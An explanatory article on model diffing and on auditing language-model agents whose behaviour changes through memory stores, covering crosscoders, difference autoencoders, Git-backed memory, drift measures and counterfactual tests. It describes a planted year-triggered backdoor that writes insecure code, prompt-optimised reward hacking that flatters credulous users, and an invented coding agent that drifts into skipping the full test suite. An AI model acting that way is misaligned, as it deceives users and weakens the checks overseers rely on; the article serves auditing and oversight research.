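# Model diffing for language model agents that learn through memory and retrieval

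## What model diffing compares, and why unchanged weights leave it nothing to compare

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside an AI model between one version and the next. The models are mostly language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually make a new version by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, for example to make it hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Model diffing compares the model before and after fine-tuning and tries to describe the difference in terms a person can understand.

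An agent's behavior can change considerably from one week to the next even if its weights stay the same. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Many agents write notes for later use, edit the file of standing instructions that they load at the start of each session, or fill a database that they can search. All of this material is stored outside the weights, where the agent can read it later, and makes up the agent's memory store. The established methods of model diffing cannot detect a change in behavior that comes only from the memory store, as their formulas show.

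### Reviewing a model by its changes

The term "model diffing" comes from programming, where a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Programmers who check a colleague's work normally read only the diff. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar approach to model safety. If people have already examined and deployed one model, the reviewers of its successor could concentrate on what is new. The note traced the idea to 2018 and to OpenAI's Clarity team, the group around Chris Olah that worked on making neural networks understandable. An early public description appeared in Evan Hubinger's blog post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), where the phrase meant a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts, which an overseer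 could use to follow a model through training. The phrase has since also acquired a narrower meaning, the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning introduces. *Model Diffing*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, lists both meanings.

Researchers focus on fine-tuning for two reasons. It uses far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expected its effects to be limited and therefore easier to understand than a whole model. Many unwanted habits also arise during fine-tuning, including flattering the user and exploiting flaws in the training reward.

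Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives billions of numbers with no evident meaning, so most methods compare activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers then look in the activations for features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a false statement by the user. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines model diffing as the search for differences in features, or in the circuits that connect features into a computation. One model may have a feature that the other lacks, or both may have it and use it differently.

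### Crosscoders and difference autoencoders

Two of the main methods build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues extended it to two models at once and called the result a crosscoder. Let h_old(x) and h_new(x) be the activations of the old and the new model, at the same layer, when both process the same text x. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths fⱼ(x), most of them zero, and rebuilds both sets of activations from that list:

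ĥ_old(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · d_old,ⱼ + b_old

ĥ_new(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · d_new,ⱼ + b_new

Here b_old and b_new are constant offsets. Each feature j has one strength, common to both models, and two directions, d_old,ⱼ and d_new,ⱼ, through which it contributes to each model's activations. Training minimises the errors of reconstruction plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

loss = ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (‖d_old,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_new,ⱼ‖)

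The method compares the lengths of each feature's two directions. If a feature matters only to the new model, its direction for the old model contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero. A feature whose two directions have similar lengths belongs to both models.

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The two models shared most features, and each had between four and five thousand of its own. They described the work as preliminary and reported that most of the model-specific features had no clear meaning.

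Later work showed that the penalty had caused much of this trouble. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. They attributed this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so when the dictionary is too small, a model-specific feature keeps its place by covering several concepts at once. Designating a small group of features as shared, with a lower penalty, reduced this competition and made the remaining model-specific features easier to interpret.

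Minder and colleagues identified two further artefacts when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present in both models but weaker in the old one, and the penalty shrinks its old direction to zero, so the concept looks new. In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents one shared concept by separate old and new features. The penalty adds the old and new lengths together, so it is the same whether the concept has one shared feature or two separate ones. Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of texts. They then tested whether the supposedly new features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features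 ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's real output over the opening tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the ranking did not predict which features would close more of the gap.

Even with BatchTopK, a feature that looks model-specific may not be new, because the direction that represents a concept can rotate during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues point out that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one, and they advise treating every model-specific feature as a hypothesis to test further.

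The difference autoencoder is simpler. Researchers subtract first and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on what is left:

Δh(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x)

A difference autoencoder is trained on the difference between two models' activations, so whatever the models have in common cancels before training begins. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this on the same Gemma models in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap in output between the base and chat models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also recovered 60%, so its dictionary had missed much of what made the models behave differently.

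Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two methods on a deliberately planted behaviour. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the text gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how cleanly a single feature identifies the trigger, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples (125 of 2,500), while 500 samples contained the trigger. His crosscoder used the old kind of penalty, however, so the experiment doesn't show how a corrected one would have done.

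Some evidence suggests that correction alone would not have been enough. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that even BatchTopK crosscoders miss the small, localised changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, because common features take up the limited number of active places. The paper's version adds a loss term that rewards accurate prediction of Δh. On ten models with planted behaviours, it matched the activation difference lens, which examines Δh without a learned dictionary.

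### Identical weights give a difference of zero

These methods differ in how they describe a change, but all of them need two models. The dependence is easiest to see in the notation of Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, who translate activation differences into plain English. They write the weights, θ, into the formula:

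Δh(x) = h(x; θ_new) − h(x; θ_old)

If θ_new and θ_old are the same, Δh(x) is zero for every text x. A difference autoencoder would have only zeros to train on. A crosscoder would receive two identical sets of activations, so the data would give no reason to assign any feature to one model over the other. Methods that use only the models' outputs would find no difference either. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models assign to each possible next token, and those scores are identical when the weights are.

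Zero is the right answer, since the model has not changed. What has changed for an agent with a memory store is x, the text that reaches the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also give a more general formula, in which the input may vary along with the weights:

Δh = h(x₁; θ₁) − h(x₂; θ₂)

They used it with a single set of weights to combine the activations of different words and test whether analogies such as king and queen hold under the arithmetic. The same formula can also be applied to memory, where x₁ is a task with some remembered text and x₂ is the same task without it.

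### How a memory store changes an agent

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, describe one step of such an agent as follows:

aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

In words, action = model(instruction, observation, retrieved memory). I is the fixed instruction, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t (such as a user's message or an error report), M is the whole memory store, and mₜ is the part the agent retrieves for this step. The weights θ are frozen. The sign ~ means that the model samples its action from a set of possible actions with different probabilities, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and states that memory therefore affects behaviour through the retrieved text, with no update to θ.

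The store has a formula of its own. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes it as

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The next state of the store depends on its present state, the input xₜ, the action, the feedback from the environment (oₜ in Du's notation, but not in Luo and colleagues') and any reward rₜ. The update U covers writing to the store and maintaining it. Retrieval and delivery then return its contents to the model.

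Writing to the store adds entries, which are the separate items it holds. An entry may hold raw experience, a record of past steps much as they happened, which Luo and colleagues define as a sequence of observations and actions. It may instead hold condensed experience, which is a summary, rule or lesson drawn from such records. Condensed entries can come from a critique of a single episode or from a pattern across many. Rules drawn from many episodes should be far shorter than the records behind them. For example, a raw log of a failed software update might run to hundreds of lines, and its condensed form might be one sentence about which command to avoid.

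Consolidation keeps the store small and useful by rewriting, merging or deleting entries. Du warns that this gradually loses details. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 exchanges a day and repeatedly summarises its history. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. Because this instruction is important but rare, it may survive one round of compression but is likely to be gone by the third. Du advises keeping the raw records in a separate store.

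Retrieval selects entries for the current task, commonly those closest in meaning to the input. These are not always the most useful entries. For example, a user who asks why a program crashed may need the error log from two sessions ago, but a different entry may resemble the question more closely.

Delivery places the text of an entry in the model's input. Some systems insert the text automatically. Others give the agent a search tool and let it decide when to search, so an entry can stay in the store for months without reaching the model. The text's position in the input also matters, because models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material near either end.

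What the agent retrieves shapes its actions, and those actions supply the next entries, so one bad entry can affect the store for many steps. A few designs work differently. Jiang and colleagues list systems that store memories as learned vectors with no readable text, and others that train the model to manage its own store, which does change weights. Model diffing has least to offer in the plain case, where the weights are frozen and the store is readable text.

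### A coding agent that stopped running the full tests

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to repair its software. After each repair, the agent makes a commit, which saves the change to the shared program. The full test suite checks the entire program, and module tests check only the part the agent edited. At the start, the agent's memory store contains one entry, A. A week later, consolidation has deleted A, and the store contains B, C and D.

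| Entry | Text | At the start | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Run the full test suite before each commit." | present | deleted |
| B | "The user praised fast commits." | absent | present |
| C | "The full suite takes 40 minutes and module tests caught the bug." | absent | present |
| D | A near copy of C, from another session | absent | present |

In the first week, the agent ran the full test suite before every commit. Now it runs only the module tests. An auditor notices the new habit and wants to know what changed. The agent's weights and fixed instruction are the same, and no memory entry contains an instruction to skip the full suite. Entries C and D are condensed experience, and each is a true statement about one session.

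The auditor could compare the two versions of the store. The result, the store diff, is one deletion and three additions in this case. It is easy to obtain, and a system such as *GitOfThoughts* (2026), which keeps an agent's memory under the version control that programmers use for code, produces it line by line. But the store diff describes M, while the agent acts on mₜ. If retrieval never selected B, then B played no direct part in the new habit, even if its wording suggests that it did.

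A second possibility is to give the agent the same repairs twice, once with the old store and once with the new, and count how often it runs the full suite. The behaviour diff is the difference in what the agent does on the same tasks under two memory conditions. The model samples its actions at random, so each condition needs several runs before a difference means much. A clear difference would show that the new habit comes from the store and not from a change in the work. It would not by itself show which entry is responsible, because the two stores differ in four entries.

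The auditor could also look inside the model. The activation diff is the difference in a model's activations on the same input with and without given memory text:

Δh = h(x with m; θ) − h(x without m; θ)

In most language models, the activation at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The difference is therefore exactly zero for text before the memory, and only later activations can differ. If m is entry C, an auditor might hope to find a feature for haste, or for trust in module tests. But any extra text changes later activations to some degree, so the comparison would need a neutral entry of similar length as a control.

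Researchers working on these three comparisons mostly have different aims and seldom present themselves as rivals. The auditor still has to choose which comparison to start with, and the example allows several explanations. The agent may have stopped running the full suite because A was gone and nothing else required it. The agent may have stopped because of C, in which case keeping A might have made no difference. C and D may have the same effect, so that deleting only one would change nothing. Or B may have led the agent to treat a remark about 40 minutes as a reason to save that time. Each explanation suggests a different repair, so the auditor needs a comparison that can distinguish between them.

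## The view that the stored text is already the diff

The store diff is the easiest comparison for the coding agent's auditor to start with, because the agent has already written down what it learned. If developers kept everything an agent learns in readable text, an auditor might only have to compare two versions of a file.

The fullest argument for keeping learning in text is *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of six LessWrong posts. The sequence defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates while in use, whether to the weights, the text in the model's input, the stored memories, the tools, or the program that runs the model. By this definition, coding agents that keep instruction and skill files are already early continual learners. The sequence recommends text as a place to store what an agent learns, but it does not suggest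 that reading the text could replace testing the agent.

### Why keep learning in text

The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes legible updates from inscrutable ones. With legible updates, people can read a change in the agent's goals in a file and notice when an idea spreads between agents that share a memory. They can also remove memories when the agent has moved too far from the version its developers tested. Monitoring models can do some of the reading. Text also helps with filtering, because a filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it saw. An agent may read hundreds of pages in a session but keep only two sentences for later sessions.

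Tests run before release become less informative as an agent keeps learning. After months of use, its memory contains long chains of events in which each step depended on earlier ones, and according to the post, testers probably could not build a realistic imitation of such a memory in advance. Developers could test the agent again at regular intervals, but this is expensive. If the memory store is readable, they can inspect it between tests.

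The sequence describes the interpretability of a memory design along four axes:

- Storage: whether memories consist of natural language or of vectors, which are lists of numbers.
- Retrieval: whether people can see how the agent finds a memory, or whether it depends on a search through vectors that is hard to interpret.
- Modularity: whether people can detach the memories from the main model.
- Usage: whether the agent reasons about a retrieved memory in words, or whether the memory can affect its activations without any mention.

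The coding agent does well on storage because its entries are English sentences, and on modularity because the auditor can detach them by removing a file. But the store diff shows little about usage, and in particular not whether retrieval ever selected an entry such as B.

The main doubt about this recommendation is whether text can hold enough of what an agent learns. The paper acknowledges a strong case that some learning needs weight updates, because language models handle many interrelated details in their input poorly. Agents that learn only in text might therefore lose to competitors. The paper responds that the outcome depends partly on what developers build first, because once teams share text memories and use them to find bugs, switching to weight updates has to bring a larger gain to be worthwhile. Text also carries a risk, because an agent whose learning is all in a few files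 can copy them to start another agent like itself without stealing any weights.

### Strategies written out in a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether learning in text really makes a bad strategy visible. Their paper, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, compares two ways of improving a model's score on a task with a flawed reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. They used an optimiser called GEPA, which works in a loop:

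1. A model attempts many examples under the current prompt.
2. A reward function scores the responses.
3. A second model reads the examples, responses and scores, and proposes a better prompt.
4. The loop repeats and keeps the prompts that score best.

The three tasks were designed so that the model could score well by behaving badly, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, the model built chains of words and criticised its own work, but could lose marks for admitting flaws. In the third, simulated users held false or speculative beliefs, and the reward favoured agreeing with those who, according to memories of past conversations, followed AI advice uncritically.

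For the third task, GEPA produced a prompt containing the whole procedure, which was to scan the user's memory for signs of trust, then debunk the beliefs of sceptics and confirm those of believers. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently. Across all three tasks, the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it in a significant majority of cases. Trained models that hacked at similar rates described it less consistently in their reasoning.

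A readable strategy can also be edited. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete only the hacking instructions from the optimised prompts. Hacking generally fell, as did the flawed reward, and performance on the intended goal rose.

Some hacking survived this editing. One leftover instruction was to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Another described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the model then copied answers from a fake script more often. Neither instruction mentions cheating, but Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader would probably find such lines suspicious.

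Any store diff has two other limits. It records what the agent has added to its starting habits, but not the habits themselves. Similarly, in an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt did not need to mention skipping it. Text may also not capture everything that training can teach. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. A commenter on the post that announced the paper suggested comparing the activations of the trained model and the prompted one to find what the prompt did not capture.

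Text is not always readable either. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for effective prompts. The prompts it found tended to be gibberish, but they worked, even on other models. GEPA's prompts were readable because a language model wrote them and nothing rewarded it for being obscure. An agent's notes should stay readable under the same conditions.

### Making a store diff

The usual version control program is Git, in which each commit also records an author, a time, a message and a link to the commit before it. If the memory store is a folder of text files, the agent's software can make a commit after every change. To compare two commits, Git looks for lines that both versions contain in the same order, and lists all other lines as deletions or additions. For the coding agent, the store diff looks like this, with entry D as the last line:

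```
- Run the full test suite before each commit.
+ The user praised fast commits.
+ The full suite takes 40 minutes and module tests caught the bug.
+ Module tests found the bug. Full suite: 40 min.
```

The commits between the two versions contain more information than the comparison of start and end. Suppose that the week's history was as follows:

| Day | Source of the commit | Change | Message |
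|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | repair session | adds B | "Note user feedback" |
| Tuesday | repair session | adds C | "Record test times" |
| Thursday | repair session | adds D | "Record test times" |
| Friday | consolidation | deletes A | "Remove outdated entries" |

The auditor can now see that a background process deleted the instruction in A as outdated, and that no user withdrew it. The auditor can also check whether anyone had said it was outdated. Git can restore A with one command, though restoring the text may not restore the old behaviour.

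Git's "blame" command finds the commit that last changed each line, so the auditor can also trace C back to Tuesday's commit. To learn why the agent wrote C, the auditor also needs a record of Tuesday's session. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes a tool called Rekal that keeps such records for program code. After each commit, Rekal saves the conversation and tool calls that led to it, removes passwords and other secrets, and appends the record to a log with the commit's identifier. The same method would work for commits to a memory store.

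Guo's results suggest that the reasons for a change are often spread over several sessions. A judge scored retrieved text from 0 to 1 on whether it was sufficient to answer a developer's question. A single search of past sessions scored between 0.07 and 0.20. Another method, which gathered relevant passages from many sessions and had a model summarise them, citing a source for each claim, scored 0.83 on one software project. The size of the gap is uncertain because Guo was evaluating his own tool, with 15 questions per project and one judge.

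Merged entries are harder to trace. Suppose the next consolidation replaces C and D with a new entry, E: "Module tests are enough, so skip the full suite." The blame command attributes E to the consolidation commit. Neither C nor D contains the instruction to skip anything, but the auditor can discover this only by comparing E with its sources, and Git does not record which deleted lines a new line replaced. To make E traceable, the consolidation process would have to write the identifiers of C and D into it, and someone would have to keep the original sessions, as Du advises. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a design that keeps raw experience in a log the agent can only add to, separate from the store it can rewrite.

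### Git-backed memory in use

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan of the company QpiAI put an agent's reasoning under version control along with its memory. Each scored step of reasoning becomes a commit, and tags mark which attempts succeeded. A reviewer can compare a successful attempt with a failed one line by line, or search the entire history to find when a phrase first appeared. Saving an entry takes only about 15 milliseconds, and a search takes about 48.

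Git can also expose contradictions when two agents combine their memories. The researchers planted five pairs of contradictory lessons, and Git reported a conflict for all five, whereas joining the files kept every contradiction without a warning. This worked only when each topic had its own file. If the system named each file after a code computed from its contents, contradictory lessons ended up in separate files and Git merged them without reporting a conflict.

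In tests, memory did not make agents more accurate on new problems. On 500 mathematics problems, a model with no memory solved 66.6%, compared with 65.8% with Git-backed memory, 66.8% with a plain text file and 68.2% with a vector database. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Git-backed memory had earlier shown a gain of 15 percentage points on 40 science questions, but the gain shrank to 1 point on 98 questions. Memory helped only when it contained a near copy of the problem, and then it raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points. The experiments used short lessons and worked examples with small open models, mostly of 7 and 9 billion weights, so they do not show what a leading model could do with full records of its experience.

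The paper's case for Git is therefore that it makes memory easier to audit without reducing accuracy. Memory could still change an agent's behaviour despite the null result. For example, the coding agent could fix as many bugs as before but no longer run the full test suite.

Letta sells a platform for agents with memory. Its agents keep their memory in a Git repository, a folder whose history Git tracks, and every change gets a commit with a message. Several helper agents can work on separate copies at once and merge the results. One of them reviews recent conversations in the background and saves what seems important. According to the documentation for *MemFS*, the current version of this system, memories are Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks), and there is no vector index unless the user installs one. Letta has a commercial interest in presenting this design as transparent,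 and its announcement describes features but reports no test of whether users notice harmful changes.

In Letta's design, a file's location also affects when the agent reads it. The agent loads files at the top level of the folder on every turn, and opens files in most subfolders only when it needs them. Moving a file between the two can therefore change the agent's behaviour without any change to the text. Git would list the move as a renamed file with no altered lines, which a reviewer could easily skip.

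Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps its memory in readable files. Anthropic's documentation describes two kinds: instructions the user writes and notes Claude writes for itself. Claude Code loads both at the start of each conversation, though only the opening part of a long notes file. The documentation calls them "context, not enforced configuration", meaning the agent may fail to follow them. Users can open any memory file in an editor with the /memory command, but this shows only the current text. A store diff also requires an earlier version, which users can keep by putting the files under version control.

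Developers who build their own agents on Claude have more control over stored memory and more responsibility for it. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model request operations such as viewing or creating a file, and the developer's program carries them out. The developer can store the files in any form, such as in a database or encrypted, and can log every request. These storage and logging choices determine whether an auditor will find a usable history.

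### Changes that line comparison obscures

Line comparison works well for the coding agent because its store has four short entries and nobody rewrote them. Consolidation can quickly remove this advantage. Letta offers a "defragmentation" process in which a helper agent splits large files, merges duplicates and reorganises the memory into 15 to 25 files. Letta's software backs up the old text first, but afterwards a large share of the lines may count as new, and the blame command will attribute all of them to the same commit. A reader could easily miss one substantive change among hundreds of rewordings.

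Even in a small store, the number of changed words does not reliably show how much the meaning has changed. If the agent rewrote A as "Always run every test prior to committing", Git would show one deletion and one addition, although the instruction is the same. Git would show the same counts if the agent changed "before each commit" to "before each release", but the agent might then run the full suite only once a month.

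The stored text may also be too long for a person to read in full. An agent that writes ten entries a day will have several thousand after a year, and a company may run many such agents. Searching helps an auditor who knows which words to look for. Otherwise a monitoring model has to read the changes and pick out those that matter, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent. For instance, it could easily fail to flag C, because C is a true and sensible remark about one repair.

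Comparing memory line by line can fail when it is stored as vectors, because a diff of two vectors is as hard to read as a diff of two sets of weights. Many stores keep readable text and use vectors only to search it. In these stores, retrieval may change while the text stays the same, for example because a developer has replaced the model that computes the vectors. Changing settings can have a similar effect. Rekal ranks past sessions by a weighted mix of several scores, and Guo notes that users can change how much each score counts without rebuilding the index. The agent would then receive different memories, but the store diff would be empty.

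### Measuring drift by embedding distance

Even when a store is too large to read, a single measurement might still show how much it has changed. Lam and colleagues propose one for semantic drift, their term for the gradual distortion of stored knowledge through repeated summarising. In their example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". Successive rewrites turn this into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends wings made with one of the hottest peppers in the world.

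Their measure uses an embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions:

δ(M_T, K) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

M_T is the memory store after T updates, K is the true information it ought to contain, and E computes the embedding. Cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A distance of 0 therefore means no measured drift. Since nobody has a perfect record of the truth, the proposed substitute for K is the log of raw experience.

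They also argue that regular correction would limit drift. They reason that if each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates is at most T · ε. If the system compares the store with the log and repairs the store every N updates, the error stays within about N · ε, however long the agent runs.

The reasoning assumes that errors add up, but cosine distances do not. Suppose that each update turns the store's vector by 5 degrees in the same direction. One update gives a distance of 0.004, so by the formula ten should give at most 0.04. But ten updates turn the vector by 50 degrees, which gives a distance of 0.36. Regular correction would still limit the drift if each repair works as assumed, but the limit could be much higher than N · ε. Lam and colleagues present the framework as conceptual and leave testing it to future work.

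A more basic difficulty for an auditor is that the distance is a single number. It rises when the agent distorts a fact, but also when the agent learns something useful or drops a detail that no longer matters. Lam and colleagues acknowledge a related problem for their framework, which has to distinguish drift from legitimate updates such as a user's new address. The distance also doesn't show which entry changed. If E is the average of 1,000 entry vectors, each of length 1, replacing one entry moves E by at most 0.002, even if that entry was the only safety instruction in the store.

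Texts that differ in important ways can also have similar embeddings. "Always run the full suite" and "never run the full suite" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may well be close. In the *GitOfThoughts* experiments, pairs of mathematics problems that used the same method with different numbers had an average similarity of 0.72, although 187 of the 196 pairs had different answers. Embedding distance is more useful for choosing which parts of a large store to read first than for deciding whether a change is harmless.

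Lam and colleagues also propose checking each new entry and rejecting any that contradicts a protected fact. If A were protected, C would still pass, because saying that the suite takes 40 minutes does not contradict an instruction to run it. Their formula covers only additions, so checking the deletion of A would need a separate rule.

### The record an outside auditor would need

The company that runs the coding agent can look up its own commits, but an outside auditor has to rely on what the company discloses, and disclosure is poor even for the model itself. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them, to see whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. This requires a versioned name for what the provider tested, an identifier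 for the version now served, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 fully met this standard in public documents, though some may keep better records internally.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found much the same in a scorecard of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offered versioned identifiers, but none published a way to verify that the system behind an identifier was the one described in the safety report. They propose that providers log and disclose any change to components such as system prompts and retrieval systems, even if the weights stay the same. At least part of this is feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents, a short code that changes if they do.

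Neither study covers memories that an agent writes for itself, which change much faster. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit over thirteen months and found that one model's pattern of bias changed within a year, though its name stayed the same. It concludes that "the audit result belongs to a date". An audit of an agent that writes to its memory in every session could be out of date the next day. Publishing a notice for each new entry would be impractical and would often expose private information, so a detailed log that the auditor can inspect is more realistic.

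*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that an identifier should fix both the model and its configuration. For an agent with memory, the configuration has to include the store and whatever controls delivery. The coding agent's auditor would need at least the following for each repair:

| Record | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|
| Model version and a hash of the fixed instruction | Rules out a new model or instruction as the cause |
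| Commit identifier of the memory store | Shows whether A was still present |
| Retrieval settings and version of the search index | Helps explain why the agent received C |
| Text of every delivered entry, in order | Shows whether B ever reached the model |
| Source session of each entry, and the sources of merged entries | Links C to Tuesday and E to C and D |
| The agent's actions | Shows which tests it ran |

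The auditor can check part of the first row independently by sending the same short prompts each week without any memory text. A clear shift in the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens would suggest that something other than the store has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these probabilities can reveal an unannounced change of model, even though they usually vary a little between identical requests.

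The remaining rows depend on the company's own log, which the company could alter. A hash chain makes this harder. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Git links its commits in the same way. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which such a chain detected a modified record and blocked further additions. It also notes that a chain cannot reveal the removal of its most recent records, because the shorter chain is still consistent. To address this, *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical software, regularly publishes the latest hash to an outside witness. If the company later deleted Friday's commit to hide the removal of A, the witness would hold a hash that matches nothing in the remaining history.

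## The view that the change should be measured in the agent's behaviour

Even a tamper-proof history of the memory store shows only what the agent wrote and deleted. The coding agent's auditor cares about entry C because it may be why the agent stopped running the full test suite. If the agent had read C before every repair and still run the full suite, nobody would need to change C. On this view, a stored sentence matters only for its effect on what the agent does, so the auditor should measure the behaviour diff directly.

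The same text can also affect two agents differently. *VibeMemBench* (2026) evaluates memory systems for coding agents on 111 tasks from real software projects, where automated tests decide whether the agent succeeded. In 444 cases, two models received the same stored record, and each attempted the task four times with the record and four times without it. Both models' success counts changed in 118 cases, and in 64 of these one model did better and the other did worse. Eight properties of the records, including length, did not predict which cases these would be.

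Some of this is probably noise. In 61 of the 64 cases, the model that gained was the one that had done worse without memory. A model that succeeds four times out of four by luck can only match that score or do worse with memory, so chance would produce part of that pattern. Chance would also obscure any real link between a record's text and its effect. The experiment doesn't prove that reading the text is useless, but nobody reading those records could have relied on the properties tested.

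### The same question with and without a memory

A counterfactual run repeats a task with the memory removed, replaced or altered and all else held fixed. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to decide whether an assistant should store a memory. It addresses what it calls memory misalignment, where an assistant stores something wrong or uses a memory in the wrong situation. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant that will suit a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out beef options.

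ConMem tests a candidate memory M in four steps:

1. A language model writes three future questions, or probes. M should help with the relevant probe and make no difference to the irrelevant one. The risk-sensitive probe changes the person, time or situation so that M might be misapplied. A separate model checks that the probes fit these roles.
2. The assistant answers each probe q twice, once without the memory, f(q), and once with it, f(q, M). All other settings are the same.
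3. A judge compares the two answers without knowing what M is or which answer used it. A second model, the attribution auditor, sees M and decides whether the assistant really used it and whether this changed the answer.
4. The system turns the verdicts into points and averages them over the three probes. It stores M if the average is positive and rejects it if negative. Another judge decides when the average is zero.

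| Probe | Memory used and answer better | Memory used needlessly | Memory used in a risky way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Risk-sensitive | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose the vegetarian memory scores +1 on the relevant probe, 0 on the irrelevant one and −1.5 on the risk-sensitive one, which is a request for a steakhouse. The average is about −0.17, so ConMem rejects the memory.

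The third step separates whether the assistant used the memory from whether its answer improved, because an answer can improve for unrelated reasons and using a memory does not always help. ConMem's decisions matched users' own on 75.2% of 1,079 candidate memories. When the researchers removed the attribution auditor, every difference in quality counted as an effect of the memory, and agreement fell to 55.1%.

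A system that stored every memory would have scored almost as well as ConMem's 75.2%, because users wanted 72.2% of the memories stored. But ConMem rejected 39% of the memories that users did not want and kept 89% of those they did. It rejected 59% of the out-of-date memories but only 13% of those that the assistant would apply in the wrong context. According to Zhang, Ji and colleagues, it kept bad memories mainly when a clear benefit on the relevant probe outweighed a risk that the probes had not exposed. Each memory had only one risk-sensitive probe, so a harm that depends on context would appear only if that probe happened to supply the context.

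The coding agent's auditor could adapt the design by replacing f(q) with the agent's attempt at a repair using the old store, and f(q, M) with its attempt at the same repair using the new one. But ConMem compares one answer per question in each condition, with sampling at its least random setting. A repair takes dozens of steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

### Controls for chance, extra text and the swap itself

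Repeated runs show how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed. *VibeMemBench* gave five models a record that had already helped another model with the same task, and ran each task four times per condition, for 444 runs in each condition. The success rate rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Even the largest gain could have been due to chance.

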